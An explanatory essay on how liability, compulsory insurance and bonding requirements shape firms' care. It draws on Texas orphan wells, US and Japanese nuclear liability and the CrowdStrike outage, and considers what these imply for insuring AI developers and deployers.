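When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator must eventually *plug* it, which means sealing it so that it doesn't leak into groundwater or the air. Plugging a well costs tens of thousands of dollars and earns nothing, and a small operator can avoid paying by going out of business. The well then becomes an *orphan well*, which only the government is left to plug. In 2001, Texas passed a law that made operators put up a financial guarantee against such costs. The economist Judson Boomhower found that pollution fell afterwards and that many of the smallest operators left the industry.

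### How limited assets weaken care

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) looked more closely at the judgment-proof firms in his earlier model, which disregard any damages beyond their assets. The deployer could spend $40,000 on monitoring to halve a 1% chance of causing $10 million in harm. If it had only $5 million in assets, monitoring would reduce the damages it expected to pay by just $25,000, so it would not buy it. It would need more than $8 million in assets for monitoring to be worth the cost.

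Negligence gives the same deployer a stronger incentive to buy the monitoring, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the safety programmes. If the monitoring counts as due care, buying it removes liability altogether, so any deployer with more than $4 million will do so. Under strict liability, monitoring only makes an accident less likely.

A firm with few assets may also run a system it ought to switch off. Suppose again that the system earns $70,000 a year and, without monitoring, does $100,000 of expected harm. A strictly liable deployer with $5 million in assets expects to pay only $50,000, so it profits from running the system. Shavell's own example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

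Such firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses he could otherwise leave to the victim. In Shavell's model, even people who dislike risk buy no cover if their assets are low enough.

### What compulsory insurance changes

A law could require the deployer with $5 million to insure against the full $10 million. The table shows the deployer's expected yearly costs, including monitoring, premiums and damages, if insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

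| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Negligence, no insurance | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability, insurer can observe monitoring | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Strict liability, insurer cannot observe monitoring | $100,000 | $140,000 |

Full cover makes the deployer face the whole cost of running the system, so it would switch off one that earned only $70,000. But the deployer still pays for monitoring only if the insurer can observe it and lower the premium in return. If the insurer cannot, compulsory insurance can make matters worse, because a deployer with $9 million that would have monitored without insurance would stop once it had full cover.

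Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a more common form of the rule, which lets a firm count its own assets and insure only the shortfall. This preserves more of the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe care. The deployer with $9 million would insure roughly the last $1 million and keep monitoring, because it would still have nearly $9 million of its own to lose. The deployer with $5 million would not monitor, with or without insurance.

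A government could instead require firms to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell found that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, partly because paying a premium leaves the firm with slightly less to lose. But an asset requirement also excludes firms that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but is expected to cause only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. Compulsory insurance excludes fewer of them, since a firm can often borrow against its future profits to pay the premium.

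### What happened when Texas required bonds

Under Section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, an operator can file a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit, or buy insurance that pays for plugging a particular well. With a bond, a surety company promises to pay the state if the operator does not, and can then pursue the operator for the money. The bond's price depends on the operator's ability to pay its environmental costs and on its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Sureties therefore have at least some of the information that Shavell's theory requires.

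The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, had already assigned the renewal months. Some operators therefore needed a bond in March, while similar operators did not need one until the following February. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used these staggered dates to compare the output of operators with and without bonds in the same month. For the other outcomes, he mainly compared the periods before and after the change.

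The next table gives the estimated percentage of operators that left the industry each year, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. The years begin in March. Operators in the smallest fifth produced less than about 1,100 barrels of oil a year, or the equivalent in gas, and those in the largest fifth produced more than about 43,000.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
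|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of operators when the rule reached them. Licence renewals in the years just before and after had no measurable effect. Many small operators also transferred their leases (rights to produce oil or gas from a piece of land). Among the smallest 60%, 12.8% of the better leases were transferred in the year of the rule, compared with 3.9% in neighbouring years. Most of the production that small operators gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

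Operators that went out of business once the rule was fully in force left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease than those that had closed before. Among the smallest 80% of operators, the reduction was 76%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%, and by 33% among the smaller operators. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) fell by 69% per working drilling rig.

Something else that changed in Texas at the same time might explain the results, so Boomhower checked the other rules that the Railroad Commission introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which did not introduce a similar insurance requirement. In that comparison, the effect on blowouts shrank to 51%, and the effects on closures and orphan wells stayed about the same.

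The Texas evidence is stronger on whether compulsory cover reduces harm than on whether insurers teach their customers to be careful. Boomhower measured violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, but operators did not need bonds until 9 to 20 months later. Operators may have been improving their records to get a better price, but sureties could hardly have been supervising them yet. Violations also fell both because some operators became more careful and because those with the worst records left.

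### Why Texas still has orphan wells

Texas nevertheless had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Better counting may explain part of the increase. The economist Sarah Armitage explains in Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?* that states found many more orphan wells once the federal government offered money to clean them up.

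The guarantees are also too small. Texas set the amounts in the early 1990s, and they fall far short of the $20,000 to $40,000 cost of plugging a well, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015. Armitage says that a bond of $5,000 to $10,000, for example, is generally too little to make an operator do $50,000 worth of plugging. She adds that regulators seem reluctant to press such companies because the companies might declare bankruptcy and walk away.

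Other states have begun to raise the amounts. New Mexico now requires $150,000 for each of the wells most likely to be abandoned, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (Peltz, 2026), written for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that worked for the change. Texas instead has a 2025 law that bars operators from leaving a well more than 25 years old inactive for more than 15 years unless the state grants an extension or approves a plan to close it.

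Weil's proposal would also leave the government to decide how much coverage to require. The cost of plugging a well is fairly easy to look up, yet Texas let the amounts it required fall decades out of date.

### Moving hazards to firms that cannot pay

Large operators often sell their wells as production declines, and the last buyer may be too poor to plug them. In *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. Wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later if they had changed hands. The sellers may be escaping liability, but small firms can also run old wells more cheaply. Overall, the transferred wells produced about as much as the others.

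Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied the same temptation in industries whose workers may fall ill many years after exposure to a dangerous substance. A small employer may no longer exist by the time its workers sue, so a large company has a reason to hand the dangerous work to a separate small one. Using data on new small firms in the United States between 1967 and 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins linked growing exposure to liability with faster entry of small corporations into risky industries.

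*Accidents Waiting to Happen* nevertheless found that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. It compared American states that imposed strict liability at different times through their own versions of Superfund. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

The clearest evidence that limited liability affects how careful companies are comes from parent companies and their subsidiaries. A parent does not usually have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Before 1998, however, some federal courts held parents responsible for a subsidiary's Superfund costs if they controlled it or could have. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in regions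 where this ruling changed the law with plants in regions whose courts already applied a narrow rule. It also compares plants across the two groups that belonged to the same parent.

Over the next five years, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5 to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection. Process improvements that reduce pollution fell by 15 to 17%. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention. The effects were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

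Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Akey and Appel mention a $4.8 billion Superfund claim against Lyondell Chemical. The company filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of the money.

### Could the same rule work for AI agents?

Many companies that deploy AI agents have little money. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem because the providers are often young companies with limited funds. Heavier liability could make this problem more common. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if the law demanded more care from agents built for a specialised field, companies such as OpenAI and Google might leave those fields to poorer firms with less reliable agents. Ringleb and Wiggins described a similar response to liability for industrial disease. This shift would be easier with AI, since a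 new company can run an agent without buying a drilling rig or a chemical plant.

Texas could enforce its rule because a well stays in one place and its operator has to renew a licence every year. Most deployers of AI agents need no licence. A company that sells access to a model over the internet could require its customers to show proof of insurance, and would have a strong reason to if it were liable for the harm they did. Shavell recommends extending liability in this way to a party that has money and can control the injurer's behaviour.

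When a model is openly downloadable, a deployer can run it on its own computers, with no supplier that could require insurance, monitor the agent or pay for the damage. The model's developer may be rich, but it cannot supervise deployers it doesn't know about. Making the developer liable would give it a reason to test the model before release, or not to release it, but would do little to make deployers more careful afterwards.

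Even a deployer that buys insurance may pay the wrong price, because a new combination of AI agents has no record of past failures, and an update to any one agent could make later records irrelevant. Wells fail in familiar ways, and there are decades of records. To estimate the danger from orphan wells, Boomhower could start from 24 confirmed cases of groundwater contamination in Texas over ten years, when the state had about 1,159 such wells at a time. That is roughly one case a year for every 480 wells, and he treats it as a minimum because some leaks go unnoticed.

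An insurer without such records may see that a deployer monitors its agent without knowing how much the monitoring helps. If it guessed that the $40,000 of monitoring prevented only $20,000 of expected harm, it would reduce the premium by $20,000, and the deployer would not buy the monitoring. For insurance to encourage care, the insurer has to observe the precaution and know roughly how much expected harm it prevents.

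Both are harder when AI systems interact. The clinic's insurer could have inspected the appointment scheduler and its overbooking rate, but not the update that the assistant company was about to issue. An insurer that covered both companies might have noticed the danger, but covering many connected companies would expose it to many claims at once.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that insurance will make insured parties less careful unless liability depends partly on verifying that an agent stays within its limits. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful about insurers, though he works for a company that insures AI. He would limit compulsory cover to catastrophic risks at a few major developers and encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly, which could get to know each developer well. The plan would do little when a small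 company cannot pay for an ordinary loss caused by its agent.

If the rule did reach small deployers, it would probably favour large ones. A company with enough assets might not need insurance, while a small one would have to pay for the insurer's inspection as well as for the risk. Suppose an inspection costs $30,000 and a small deployer's agent does $5,000 of expected harm a year. A deployer that earned $20,000 a year from the agent would have to close, even though the agent did more good than harm.

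In Texas, the environment benefited when small operators left the industry, because the firms that took over had better records. Nobody has comparable records for AI deployers, and a large company that runs thousands of copies of one agent could cause more harmful interactions than many small companies would. New Mexico and Utah let low-risk operators put up less money per well, which lowers the cost for careful small firms. A similar discount for AI agents would require knowing which agents were low-risk.

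## Nuclear power: liability for catastrophic and irreversible losses

Texas can ask an oil operator to guarantee the cost of plugging a well because that cost is modest and easy to look up. A nuclear accident can do more harm than any operator or insurer could pay for, and nobody knows beforehand how much. The United States makes the owners of its large reactors share the cost of an accident at any one of them, but caps the total. Japan set no cap, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011 its government had to supply nearly all the money the operator owed.

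### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to invest in nuclear power. The table shows who would pay today for harm to the public, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
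|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Congress decides | Not fixed |

A single pool of insurers sells the private cover, at an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors pay equal amounts per reactor, whoever caused the accident. The private cover and these payments together provide about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability.

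Victims might wait years for full compensation. Owners can be required to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. If damages exceed the cap, the Act sets out special procedures for Congress to consider further compensation but does not identify a source of money.

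In return for the cap, owners accept all liability for harm to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defences. Victims therefore don't have to prove negligence or work out whether the fault lay with the operator or one of its suppliers. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so victims have no other insurance to turn to. In 2024 Congress extended the Act again, by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

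The largest claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Private insurance covered all of this, so reactor owners have never had to contribute to the cost of another owner's accident.

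### Why operators inspect one another

Holmstrom's work on teams suggests that sharing a loss should make each operator less careful. If an accident at a plant with one reactor did $10 billion in harm, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay $100 million for each reactor. The owner of the failed plant would pay no more towards the public's losses than the owner of another, well-run reactor. It would probably lose its reactor too, so it still has a strong reason to be careful. Sharing the loss also gives the other owners a reason to care how that plant is run.

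Unlike the trading firms in the flash crash, which could not see one another's settings, nuclear operators arranged to inspect one another's plants. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of its own specialists and experts from other power companies to review every American reactor about every two years. Chief executives receive the results in person, as INPO's president explained in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

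INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it can put considerable pressure on an operator. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, INPO's ratings affect insurance premiums and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a company ignored INPO's warnings. INPO passed them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

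A power company would find it difficult to leave INPO. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site, separate from the insurance that covers harm to the public. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the power companies own, sells this cleanup insurance, and its members must belong to INPO.

Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that Price-Anderson produced INPO, because Three Mile Island made operators realise that they were insuring one another. This may be part of the explanation, but the shared payments look rather small. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident somewhere in the industry that used up the whole fund, the expected cost would be about $166,000 a year per reactor, and halving the risk would save about half that. Owners would lose far more if another accident turned the public against nuclear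 power and the government closed their plants. Trout also gives weight to the industry's shared reputation and to the constant threat of tougher regulation.

Trout reports that researchers who studied INPO found it very effective. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by NEI, the industry's trade association, also describes an improving safety record. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. The operators have remained members throughout, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare them with. The NRC also added requirements of its own after Three Mile Island.

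Nuclear liability in the United States operates alongside federal regulation, so it is not evidence of how well liability would work without licensing and inspection. A company needs a licence before it can run a reactor, and carrying insurance is one of the conditions. When a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, likewise said that any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

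### Is the cap a subsidy?

Opponents of Price-Anderson argue that the cap subsidises nuclear power by lowering its insurance costs and sparing it the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get secure compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be true. An operator with $5 billion in assets and no insurance could pay its victims at most $5 billion, so victims would be better off with the $16.3 billion scheme. But if the harm came to $100 billion, victims would have to ask Congress for the other $83.7 billion.

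The size of the subsidy depends mainly on how likely such an accident is. If a reactor had a 1 in 1 million chance each year of doing $100 billion in harm, the expected loss above the cap would be about $84,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be $8.4 million. A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million, so the subsidy would be about 8% of the premium in the first case and more than seven times the premium in the second. Estimating the subsidy therefore requires forecasting the probability of an accident, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

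Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net revenue. This record is encouraging but not conclusive, because any insurer of rare disasters makes money until one happens.

The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima accident did more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of shared payments.

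### Fukushima and unlimited liability

In March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Under Japanese law, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had unlimited liability, whether or not it had been negligent. By March 2026, it had paid ¥11.68 trillion, according to a report by Japan's Board of Audit described in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). About ¥7.94 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and the rest went to decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil. TEPCO expected the total to reach ¥13.76 trillion, up from a 2021 estimate of ¥12.32 trillion.

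Cover arranged before the accident paid for very little of this. By August 2026, TEPCO had received ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). That corporation, a state-backed body set up after the accident, had given TEPCO ¥11.55 trillion in grants, about 60 times as much.

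The government borrows the money for these grants and is recovering it slowly. Japan's nuclear operators together pay ¥194.6 billion a year, of which TEPCO's share is ¥67.5 billion. TEPCO also owes a special charge that varies with its finances. It paid ¥230 billion for 2023 but nothing for 2022, when it made a loss. The state-backed body also owns TEPCO shares and hopes to gain ¥4 trillion by selling them, but at their average price in fiscal 2025 the gain would be only about ¥1 trillion.

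If everything goes to plan, the government will recover its money in 2050. If the share price and the special charge stay at their recent levels, recovery will take until 2065. Auditors assumed that the grants would reach ¥15.4 trillion and calculated that TEPCO's own contributions would cover between 33% and 37% of that in these two cases. Other power companies will pay much of the remainder. Taxpayers are also paying the interest on the government's loans, and at March 2026 rates that interest would be about ¥100 billion a year.

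Japan thus ended up with shared payments similar to the American ones, but only after the accident. Because the other operators had not known they would pay for TEPCO's mistakes, they had less reason to inspect its plant beforehand.

Unlimited liability did not prevent the Fukushima accident, but the reason is unclear. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, finding that they could have prevented the disaster by taking due care, Reuters reported. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami. The first ruling implies that the prospect of unlimited damages did not make the executives act on a danger they could have seen, while the second implies that they had no reason to expect the damages. Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for unknown dangers, but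 it does not guarantee that the company will find them.

TEPCO's unlimited liability was also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because the company could not lose more than it had and the government chose to keep it in business. Bankruptcy might have deterred other companies more, but it could have left victims with less money. A government that wants victims fully compensated will find it hard to refuse a rescue, and executives can anticipate this.

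We cannot tell from one accident how many others the law prevented, but liability has not made every Japanese operator honest about its risks. In 2026, the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric Power resigned because the company had for years manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors it was applying to restart, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*.

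Regulation might not have prevented the Fukushima accident either. In September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to compensate 103 evacuees regardless of negligence, but did not hold the government responsible. Following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, the Osaka court found a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened even if the government had used its regulatory powers, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

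### Losses that money cannot repair

More than 22,600 people were still living away from home in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). A group of evacuees who had moved to Hokkaido settled with TEPCO that year. Their leader, Seiichi Nakate, said the money was "far from enough to make up for our indescribable suffering", according to Adnkronos' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO*.

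Damages are supposed to compensate victims and deter injurers. They cannot fully compensate for an irreversible loss, since no payment can bring back the dead or restore a town whose residents have settled elsewhere. But they can still give a company good reason to prevent deaths, if the court sets a high enough amount for each death and the company could pay it.

Liability deters too little when the harm exceeds what the company owns. A company with $20 billion loses the same $20 billion whether it causes a $200 billion disaster or a $2 trillion one. Suppose the larger disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and a $10 million safeguard would reduce it to the smaller one. The safeguard would prevent $18 billion in expected harm, but the company would save nothing by buying it. Limited assets can remove the incentive to make a disaster less severe even when the company still has some reason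 to make it less likely.

After the worst disasters, there may be no court to award damages and nobody to collect them. Weil would therefore charge punitive damages for such risks after smaller accidents. Compulsory insurance also takes payment before the disaster, through premiums, but an insurer that expected never to pay a claim would have little reason to charge for the risk.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value as wilderness is uncertain. Developers can wait and build later, but they cannot restore the area once they have built. Arrow and Fisher showed that the lost opportunity to learn should therefore count against building now, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

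An invented example applies this to AI. A company has a system that is 90% likely to be safe. If safe, it will earn $110 million if deployed now or $100 million if deployed in a year. If unsafe, it will earn nothing and do $700 million of permanent harm if deployed. Tests over the next year will show whether it is safe. Deploying now has a positive expected value of $29 million, but waiting is worth $90 million because the company can cancel the deployment if the system fails the tests.

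If the company could repair the harm for $20 million, deploying immediately would be worth $97 million and there would be no reason to wait. So the value of waiting depends on both the harm being permanent and the company having better information later.

A strictly liable company that could pay the full $700 million would choose to wait. A company with only $50 million to lose would deploy immediately, because it would expect to make $94 million by deploying and $90 million by waiting. Strict liability can therefore produce the right delay, but only in companies that can pay the full damages.

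Waiting is not always cautious, because the delay also does permanent harm if the system would have helped doctors save lives during that year. If tests cannot reveal how the system will interact with other systems, the company may learn nothing by waiting. A small deployment that the company can reverse may then be more useful.

### Applying the nuclear model to AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes a similar arrangement for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It would cover events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

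Trout defends the cap partly because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap well above those assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make more money available for compensation than unlimited liability without insurance. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them less active. But Shavell's work on activity levels suggests that less activity could be an advantage when a system is expected to do more harm than good.

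The insurers would have almost no past disasters from which to calculate premiums. Trout expects them to study how a disaster could happen, inspect developers and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do. Insurers in many markets hesitate to fund research because their competitors benefit too. Catastrophic AI risks would probably be so large that insurers would have to pool their money and would no longer be competing. The argument is plausible for a few large developers, but a pool could not inspect thousands of small deployers in the same detail.

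Making the developer solely liable would also work less well when AI systems interact. If agents from two developers caused a disaster together, victims would know to sue developers, but a court might still have to divide the loss between the two. Deployers decide which systems to connect, but they would face no liability for connecting them carelessly. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

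### The state as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed a separate government insurance scheme for risks too large for private insurers. It would cover developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, who would pay a fee for every training run. The fees would have to reflect the danger better than those nuclear operators once paid for government cover. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not reduce them by running the plant more safely.

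The government would get its probability estimates by surveying experts, most of them independent, and the developers would also take part. Nobody can check an expert's estimate against a catastrophe that has not happened, so Trout would use a scoring method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predicted that 15% of them would put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but 30% did, those 30% would receive a bonus.

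In theory, experts do best by being honest if they expect most of the others to be. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Developers might also collude, and Trout proposes heavy fines for doing so. The government would spend some of the fees on safety research, adding money to projects that developers choose to support and favouring those with many contributors.

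This arrangement returns part of the forecasting to the state. An agency would write the survey questions, so it would have to think of a disaster before anyone could estimate its probability. Under ordinary strict liability, however, a company pays for a harm even if nobody had imagined it. An unexpected interaction between several companies' agents is the kind of danger that a list of questions might miss. The agency could ask about interactions in general, but developers would learn little from such a vague question about what to fix.

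The agency would also have to put a dollar value on the harm from each disaster. If the experts estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster and the agency valued the harm at $1 trillion, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. If the agency valued the harm at $5 trillion, the fee would be $500 million for the same estimated probability.

The experts would supply the probabilities and developers would still choose their own precautions, so the state would need to know less than it would to write detailed safety rules. But the scheme is closer to a tax than to liability after the fact, as Trout accepts. The fee also pays for cover that might be worthless, since Trout concedes that governments too are judgment-proof against an existential disaster. The fee could still discourage dangerous training, but nobody would be compensated after such a disaster.

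A tax on training has another weakness when the danger comes from interaction, because the harm may depend on how many copies of a model are running and what they connect to, which nobody knows when training begins. Two developers could each pay the right fee for their own model, and their customers could still combine the models in a dangerous way that neither fee reflected.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report that Trout led with contributors from insurers, AI companies and universities, proposes combining private and public cover. Private insurers would support the jointly owned, NEIL-like insurer that Trout had already proposed for leading developers, and the government would cover losses too large for the industry. In return, the government could demand contributions or better security. It could also give insurers summary results from secret tests of dangerous abilities.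 Trout and colleagues warn against a free guarantee, citing evidence that federal support for terrorism insurance in the United States made policyholders less careful.

Price-Anderson's shared payments require the government to forecast much less than Trout's survey does, because their size depends on the harm that actually happens. Suppose five AI developers each agreed to pay up to $20 billion after a disaster at any one of them. Each would bear a fifth of the shared cost, so it would have a stronger reason to inspect the others than the owner of one reactor among 95 has. The government would have to decide who joined and how much they could owe, but it wouldn't need to list every possible disaster.

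The developers would have to open their laboratories to direct competitors or to an inspector they all trusted. Each would also need to have $20 billion available when payment was due, possibly just after a disaster had destroyed confidence in the whole industry. Even if they met these conditions, the scheme could make them pay only if someone was still able to collect the money after the disaster.

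## The CrowdStrike outage and the insurers: losses that strike many policyholders together

The owners of American reactors can promise to pay for one another's accidents because an accident at one plant normally leaves the others running. Most insurance depends on the same condition, since premiums from the many customers without losses in a given year pay the claims of the few who have them. Insurance works poorly for *correlated losses*, which tend to strike many policyholders at once. Software can cause such losses because thousands of companies may run the same program. In July 2024, a mistake by the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers at airlines, banks and hospitals on a single day. The outage tested whether the law could make a supplier pay and whether insurers would cover a shared failure.

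### One faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company released a Falcon update that crashed the Windows computers that received it. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the number of crashed computers at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

The outage was not an interaction harm, because the update could crash a computer that was connected to nothing else. But an insurer would face the same problem if many customers' AI systems failed together, whatever the cause.

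Parametrix, a company that models and insures such failures, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. According to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024), average losses ranged from $6 million per manufacturer to $143 million per airline. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the total, because large companies bear much of their own risk and their policies had low limits. CyberCube, another modelling firm, put insured losses across the whole market at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. CIO Dive reported that this could still be the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance.

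United Airlines had a great deal of insurance but still bore much of its loss from the CrowdStrike outage. Its policies covered up to $200 million of losses above the first $50 million (Romero 2026, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*). United put its covered loss at $113.7 million, so its insurers would owe at most $63.7 million. United says seven of them paid and one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share.

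United and its insurer Homesite sued each other in July 2026, two years after the outage. The dispute is partly about $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels, travel credits and other compensation for stranded passengers. United says the law required these payments, but Homesite says United itself called its travel certificates gestures of goodwill. Homesite also alleges that United has already recovered some of its losses from others (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Homesite's policy covers only losses above about $95 million. Without the passenger payments, United's loss would be $93.2 million and Homesite would owe nothing.

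### Delta's lawsuit and the limits of liability

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and said the outage had cost it $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024.

The negligence case against CrowdStrike looks much simpler than a case over harm from interacting AI systems would be. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update to everyone at once without proper testing, and that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. A court could decide whether CrowdStrike should have run that test without knowing how any other company's software behaved.

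The main obstacle is the contract between the two companies, which caps the damages CrowdStrike can owe. Suppose, using invented odds, that a safeguard would reduce the chance of a $500 million loss to one customer from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm, but it would save a supplier whose liability is capped at $10 million only $50,000 in expected damages. The cap weakens the supplier's incentive to take care just as a lack of assets would, even if the supplier has plenty of money.

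Caps are reasonable because a supplier without one would have to charge all its customers for the risk of a huge claim from an airline, while the airline knows its own exposure and can prepare for it. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and its refusal of help. United cancelled about 1,600 flights and had its systems back within three days, while Delta's disruption lasted well into the following week. The comparison suggests that customers can reduce their losses, and a cap gives them a reason to do so. It doesn't prove that Delta was careless, because the two airlines may have had different numbers of affected computers.

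CrowdStrike also relies on a rule about *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. If a lorry hits a bridge and closes it, the driver will usually have to pay for the bridge but not for lost sales at shops on the far side. The rule stops one mistake from producing an almost unlimited number of claims, and it leaves companies to divide financial risks between themselves when they have a contract. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike argued that in Georgia the rule prevents Delta from using tort law to recover its economic losses.

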